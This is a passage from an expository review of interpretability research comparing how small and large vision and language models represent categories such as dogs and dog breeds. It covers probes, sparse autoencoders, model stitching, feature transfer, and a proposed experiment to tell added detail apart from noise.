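Accuracy didn't rise with size in either family. Shuffling the parents as a control reduced average accuracy over all subjects to below 0.02, so the method recovers real relations. In the largest model, the method recovered the parent of most organisms, but changing the direction rarely changed the model's answer, so the output depended mostly on something else.

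These results are compatible with larger models holding more detail. The table covers only examples that all four models answered correctly, which excludes any facts that only the larger models could answer correctly. Identifying the parent category also doesn't require distinguishing its members. For example, a model that gave every spaniel the same vector could still identify them all as dogs.

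Probes of broad word categories have the same limitation. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether the word vectors of Pythia models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters separate groups such as animals and foods. Its main test also allows "dog" in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, so a probe's success may come partly from spelling variants. The researchers therefore repeated the test with all forms of a word kept in the same set.

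### Comparison with human categories

People don't always use all the detail they have. In an example from *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), someone hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground and remembers a "big scary dog near kids". The memory leaves out the breed, though the listener may well know what a Labrador is.

The study compares how people and language models trade such compression against meaning. The models' groupings broadly match human categories, but they reflect less well which members people consider typical, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. BERT, a small model by current standards, matched human categories about as well as some much larger models. Typicality is different from level of detail, since a model could separate every breed and still not place the most typical dogs near the centre of the category. The researchers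 describe their measures as a proxy that doesn't capture all aspects of human abstraction.

For vision models, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) introduces Levels, a collection of human similarity judgements covering both broad and fine distinctions. The paper concludes that vision models don't capture all levels of the human hierarchy accurately, and it describes retraining models to match human judgements better. A model can therefore represent a lot of detail and still differ from people in how it relates the broad categories. A single score for similarity to humans would not show at which level the model differs.

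### Sparse autoencoders and the number of dog features

Probes and human judgements can test only the distinctions that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for distinctions without labels. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a model's representation h from a dictionary of directions, or features, of which only a few are active for any one input:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

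Here d₁ to dₘ are the features, and a₁ to aₘ are their strengths, most of which are zero. Training minimises

‖h − Σ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ aⱼ

The first term is the error in reconstructing h, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. A feature that is active mainly on pictures of dogs or text about dogs is a candidate "dog" feature.

The number of such features depends on m, the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary has room for only one feature related to dogs, that feature will probably point toward the average dog. With room for more, the autoencoder can reduce its error by using separate features for spaniels, terriers and hounds, which researchers call feature splitting. The number of dog features then rises from one to three, although the model and its representation haven't changed.

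A second effect, absorption, stops the general feature from activating on some of the examples it should cover. Suppose the representation of a spaniel is the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular "spaniel" direction, each of length 1. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, both must activate with strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the directions can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors using the combined feature for spaniels and keeping the "dog" feature for other dogs.

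*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves a general version of this result. For a general feature and a more specific one, the autoencoder can shift gradually from no absorption to full absorption while still rebuilding every input perfectly. The penalty falls throughout this shift, as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs. A "dog" feature that does not activate on spaniels is therefore no evidence that the model fails to treat spaniels as dogs. A linear probe on the original representation could still easily identify them as dogs.

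Counting dog features in a small and a large model would be misleading if the dictionaries differed in size. Using the same size for both doesn't fully solve the problem. A large model may distinguish more things of every kind, and these would have to share the same number of dictionary entries. Its dictionary could then contain fewer dog features than the small model's, even if the large model represents dogs in more detail. But if the dictionary grows in proportion to the model's width, the larger model may show more splitting only because its dictionary is larger.

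A fairer comparison would train dictionaries of several sizes on each model, using the same inputs, and record the size at which breeds first get their own features. A probe could then measure how much breed information remains when each dictionary reconstructs the model's representations. If the larger model needed a bigger dictionary to preserve the same share of its breed information, this would suggest that it spreads that information over more features. Testing whether it distinguishes more breeds would still require a probe on the original representations.

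## Telling model-specific detail from noise and from rearrangement

If a small and a large model represent dogs differently, the difference has at least four possible explanations. The large model may have added detail, drawing every distinction the small one draws and more. It may have rearranged the same detail, for instance by grouping dogs by coat where the small model groups them by size. It may have compressed the detail, either by merging breeds or encoding them along fewer directions. Or the small model may have the same representation with more noise, meaning errors that vary at random from one training run to another.

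### What each account predicts

Linear maps can help tell these accounts apart. A linear map multiplies one model's representation of a dog by a fixed matrix and adds a constant to estimate the other model's representation.

Suppose a small model represents dogs by size alone, and a large one represents them by size and coat. A map from the large model to the small one only has to drop the coat. No map can recover the coat from the small model, because an Afghan hound and a greyhound are about the same size and so have the same representation there.

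If both models represent size and coat, but the large one stretches size by a factor of three, their kernels differ, yet a map can recover either model's representation from the other's. If the small model instead adds random errors as large as the distinctions, a map explains half of the variation in either direction, because squared correlation is symmetric.

As an example of compression, suppose the small model uses the earlier 15-dimensional arrangement of 16 breeds, while the large model uses the four-trait code. A linear map can convert each breed's position in the small model into its code in the large one. A linear map from the codes back to the positions can fill only four of the 15 dimensions.

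| Test | Added detail | Rearrangement | Compression | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed probes | Large model does better | Both do equally well | Large model does no better, and does worse if it merges breeds | Large model does better, but combining several small runs narrows the gap |
| Agreement between training runs | High within each size, lower between sizes | High within each size and lower between sizes, if size determines the arrangement | High among small runs; large runs may choose different codes | Lowest among small runs |
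| Linear maps | Large to small works; small to large fails | Both work, if the rearrangement is linear | Small to large works; large to small fails | Both work partly |
| Changing a breed feature | Changes the answer only in the large model | Changes the answer in both | In the large model, one change affects several breeds | Changes the answer in both, but less reliably in the small model |

No single row distinguishes all four accounts. More than one can be true at the same time, since a large model might add rare breeds and also rearrange common ones.

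### Noise and the frequency of words

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* sets out the noise account in most detail. It models a representation as

f(x) = A × ( Z(x) ⊙ M(x) ) + η(x)

Z(x) is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes an input has, such as "dog" or "long-haired". It depends only on the input, so all models share this signal. M(x) gives the strength of each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A assigns each attribute a direction. Both M and A vary between models, and the paper calls this variation "bias". The last term, η(x), is noise from learning on limited data.

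Different values of M and A correspond to rearrangement. The paper's formal results don't cover added detail, because they assume that every attribute of an input receives at least a minimum strength. A small model that had never learned "spaniel" would break this assumption.

The evidence for noise comes from single English words. The researchers sorted words by frequency into groups of 500 and measured mKNN between language models and text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search. The models agreed more on frequent words. As words became rarer, agreement fell roughly in line with the increase in 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error of an average depends on the number of samples in the same way, so by this rule a word four times as rare has twice as much noise. The trend remained when the researchers used only words that every model processes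 as a single unit, and when they used only nouns, verbs or adjectives.

The same trend could arise if models did not encode some attributes of rare words. Two models that had never learned how an otterhound differs from a foxhound would also have different nearest neighbours for "otterhound". Repeated training runs could help distinguish these cases.

The paper suggests that stronger models agree more because they usually learn from more or better-filtered data and so have less noise. Across 435 pairs of models, agreement tended to rise with the amount of text or number of pictures used to train whichever model in the pair had less training data. This links noise more directly to the amount of data than to the number of parameters.

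Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the rest removed some of the bias and raised agreement for every pair of models. Features from sparse autoencoders usually agreed better than the full representations did, especially between vision and language models. Part of the disagreement between models is therefore a difference in arrangement that researchers can undo.

If noise were the only difference between two sizes of model, the agreement within each size would determine the agreement between them. Let r be the correlation between two runs' lists of distances between dogs. If the noise in different runs is independent, then

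r(small, large) = √( r(small, small) × r(large, large) )

For example, if small runs correlate at 0.64 with one another and large runs at 0.81, small and large runs should correlate at 0.72. A measured value of 0.50 would mean that the two sizes also differ systematically.

### Which dimensions reappear in other models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for structure that recurs across 162 vision models. They used 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, and split each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a weight of zero or more. They scored how closely each dimension matched its counterparts in the other models, correcting for chance.

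About 78 per cent of the variation in the most widely shared tenth of the dimensions was between categories, while about 71 per cent of the variation in the least shared tenth was within categories. Human raters saw no common theme in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared ones. These results are direct evidence that vision models share coarse structure more than fine structure.

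Removing one of the least shared dimensions harmed the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a widely shared one. But a dimension with a large effect on those similarities can still be an accident of one training run. The least shared dimensions may also reflect viewpoint, colour or texture rather than anything like breed.

Model size had almost no correlation (0.08) with how widely a model's dimensions were shared. However, the models also differed in many other ways, and Mahner and colleagues gave each one 50 dimensions regardless of its size. Fifty dimensions for 1,854 categories leave little room to distinguish dog breeds. The categories are about as broad as "dog", and each has only 12 pictures, too few to test how a model arranges breeds.

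*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares models within a single category, birds. Two copies of the vision model DINO, fine-tuned on bird species with different random seeds, had an average similarity of about 0.89. DINO and a model with different pretraining scored about 0.80. Both copies started from the same pretrained weights, so two models trained separately from scratch would probably score below 0.89.

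Two models that represent varied pictures similarly may not represent dogs similarly. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares models that learned from labels with models that learned from pictures and captions. The similarity between two such models on varied pictures was a poor predictor of their similarity on specialised collections. It was a better predictor for self-supervised models, which learn from pictures alone.

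### When the measuring tool causes the disagreement

Some researchers compare the features that sparse autoencoders find in each model. This adds another source of differences, because two autoencoders can find different features in the same model.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. Smaller dictionaries matched better. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), dictionaries of 15 features matched at an average rate of about 93 per cent. So if 70 per cent of the features in a large model had no match in a small one, that alone would not be evidence that the models differed.

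In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent of them. Taken together, the unstable features in each run covered nearly the same directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features placed in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of axes can describe the same plane. Similarly, one autoencoder might describe dogs by size and coat length, and another by how "large and shaggy" or "large and sleek" they are. These would look like different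 knowledge if compared feature by feature, but comparing the planes they span would show that one is a rearrangement of the other. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

In an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across independent runs, yet automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well. A plausible label such as "terriers" is therefore weaker evidence that a feature isn't noise than the feature's reappearance in independent runs.

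Some comparisons use a network's own units instead of an autoencoder's features. *Universality*, a set of teaching notes (Yao and Feucht, 2024), describes "Rosetta neurons", which are units in different vision models that respond to the same patterns. Larger and better-performing models have more of these neurons, which suggests that larger models share more features. But a larger network also has more units that could match by chance.

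### Maps between small and large language models

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The first part of network A processes the text, a linear map translates the result, and the later layers of network B finish the prediction. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this in both directions with three pairs of language models. The table gives the error in predicting the next word.

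| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Mapping from the small model to the large one raised the error by 11 to 39 per cent relative to the model that finishes the prediction, and mapping from large to small raised it by 8 to 17 per cent. The larger increase from small to large is consistent with the large model adding detail, but the increase from large to small should then have been close to zero. In the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, the small-to-large combination even predicted text better than the large-to-small one. The results therefore support added detail only weakly. Some of the increase in error might come from imperfectly matched layers or from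 a nonlinear rearrangement.

A linear map from a small model to a large one could also fit poorly because the small model's layer is narrower, even if both models have the same concepts. The map's output can span at most as many dimensions as the narrower layer has. Testing only on dogs would largely avoid this problem, because representing breeds takes relatively few dimensions.

Chen and colleagues obtained a clearer result by training probes on the smaller Pythia model and applying them to the larger model's representations, mapped into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight tasks, these probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model. The mapping therefore preserved the distinctions the probes detect, which would be expected whether the larger model adds detail to the smaller model's representations or rearranges them.

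They also examined which features of GPT-2 small transferred to GPT-2 medium. To separate structural features from semantic ones, they had a language model rewrite sentences with new content but the same structure. Features active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for "increasingly specific semantic directions".

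This experiment cannot directly test the added-detail account, because the features came from the small model and so none of them could be a distinction found only in the large one. If the large model contained everything in the small one, all the small model's features should have transferred. Some semantic features did not transfer, which suggests that the models also differ in some other way, or that the map was imperfect.

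### Moving a dog feature to a larger model

According to the Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis, models of the same family have linearly related representations because they use features from one universal set. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's representation to change its output.

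In one example, they took a feature for mentions of dogs from an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, mapped it into Gemma 2 9B and added it there. The larger model then continued a passage about something else with a dog-catcher, fleas and a puppy's obedience trial. In multiple-choice tests on other subjects, mapped vectors usually had effects similar to those of vectors found directly in the larger model.

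The small model's concept of a dog therefore has a usable counterpart in the larger model. For a concept as broad as "dog", this is consistent with all four accounts. They would differ for a feature such as "spaniel, not terrier", especially one found in the large model and mapped to the small one. The larger model was also less than five times the size of the smaller one. Bello and colleagues say it is unclear whether a 100-million-parameter model could steer one with 70 billion, and note that another group had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

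Their comparison of whole dictionaries is less convincing. They fitted a linear map from the 16,384 features of the larger Gemma model to those of the smaller one, and report a total error of about 114. If each feature has length 1, as is usual, the smaller model's features have a total size of √16,384 = 128, so the map leaves (114/128)², or about 79 per cent, of the squared size unexplained. Unrelated features of the same length would leave about 78 per cent unexplained, because a map from the larger model's 3,584 dimensions can fit the other 22 per cent by chance. The researchers report much larger errors for random matrices, but that comparison is fair only if the random entries had the same scale.

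In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) compared models that differ much more in size, DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They used information imbalance, the directional score that Edamadaka and colleagues applied to models of matter. To compute it, they found each text's nearest neighbour in one model and checked how highly that neighbour ranked in the other. The score is close to 0 if the first model predicts the second well, and about 1 if it predicts nothing.

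DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 predicted each other's representations equally well in the middle layers, but in the second half of the networks, DeepSeek-V3 predicted Llama 3 much better than the reverse. Symmetric scores such as CKA and mKNN cannot detect this difference. Extra detail in DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, could explain the difference, but so could noise that hides only faint distinctions in Llama 3. The models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the cause.

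### What similarity leaves undetermined

Two models could agree perfectly on which pictures are similar, and that agreement would still not determine what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026) raise this objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, drawing on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse causes an error, or it might represent "dog or horse in poor light", in which case there is no error. The pattern of causes alone cannot determine which is right, and finding a second system with the same pattern does not help.

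One response is that a state's content depends on its function, so the state represents whatever it is supposed to help the system respond to. Some philosophers define function in terms of evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which a function can also come from learning and from a history of successful use. They conclude that researchers need to examine how later parts of a model use a representation. A weaker form of the hypothesis, that models come to share useful statistical structure, does not require settling these questions.

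Two networks can also behave identically and work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw a single picture by computing a colour for every pixel position. Because position is the only input, an image can show each hidden unit's full behaviour. The paper compares a network evolved through open-ended search with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

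The evolved network nearly had one reusable component for each aspect of the picture. In the trained network, several disconnected pieces did the same job, and changing one aspect of the picture disturbed others. By analogy, a dog classifier might have one mechanism for spaniels on grass and another for spaniels indoors, and still name every spaniel correctly. These are toy networks, and the difference came from how they developed, not from their size. But they show that a large model could name breeds more accurately than a small one without representing them in a more orderly way.

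Stitching shows that a network can use a translated representation, but it can also mislead. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, points out that a map may draw on information that the original network contains but ignores. Grant's method instead looks for the part of each representation that affects behaviour, and swaps that part between networks in both directions. For a small network S and a large network L, the swap would work as follows:

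1. Give S a picture of a spaniel and L a picture of a terrier.
2. Rotate each representation, using learned matrices Q_S and Q_L, so that a few coordinates hold the breed and the rest hold everything else.
3. Replace L's breed coordinates with those from S, and rotate back:

h_new = Q_L⁻¹ ( breed part of Q_S h_S, remaining part of Q_L h_L )

4. Let L finish its computation. If the two networks encode breed in compatible ways, L should now answer "spaniel" but still describe the terrier's pose and background.

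Grant tested the method mainly on small networks that count, and found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task. Applying the method to breeds would partly answer the objection about content, because the swap shows what a state does in the network and the training task defines what counts as an error. If the terrier's representation contains breed information that never affects the answer, the network has that information but does not use it as a representation of breed.

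### An experiment to separate the accounts

A decisive experiment would train one family of captioning networks at four sizes, from one million to one billion parameters, with five random seeds at each size. Their captions would show whether they use what they represent. All 20 networks should have the same patch size and train on the same pictures and captions. Saving copies of each network throughout training would allow comparisons both at equal error and at each network's best performance. Additional runs could vary depth and width separately.

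The test set would contain 8,000 pictures, ten for each combination of 50 breeds, four poses and four settings. Every breed would appear equally often in each pose and setting, so a network could not identify border collies from a grassy background. The researchers would also need to know how often each breed occurred in the training data.

They would then measure four things:

1. Probes would test how well each network separates breeds, poses and settings. Classification by nearest neighbours would serve as a check, since probes favour wide layers.
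2. Correlations between distances would show how well runs agree on the arrangement of breeds. There would be 40 pairs of networks of the same size and 150 pairs of different sizes, enough to check the noise formula.
3. Linear maps in both directions, fitted on half the pictures and tested on the rest, would show which breed distinctions carry over. Maps between runs of the same size would provide a same-modality ceiling.
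4. Swaps of breed coordinates would show whether the networks use those distinctions in their captions.

Noise and missing detail could still look alike if the breeds a small network fails to encode vary from run to run, since combining the runs would recover most breeds in either case. Results for individual breeds would help distinguish the two. If a breed is missing from some runs, probes should perform at chance in those runs and recognise it well in the others, whereas with noise they should recognise it moderately well in every run.

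Suppose that networks of all sizes separated the 20 most common breeds, but only the two larger sizes separated the other 30. The larger networks would have added detail if maps for those 30 breeds worked only from large to small, and swapping the breeds' coordinates changed the larger networks' captions. They would also have rearranged distinctions already present in the small networks if agreement between sizes on the 20 common breeds was lower than the noise formula predicts, but maps for those breeds worked in both directions.
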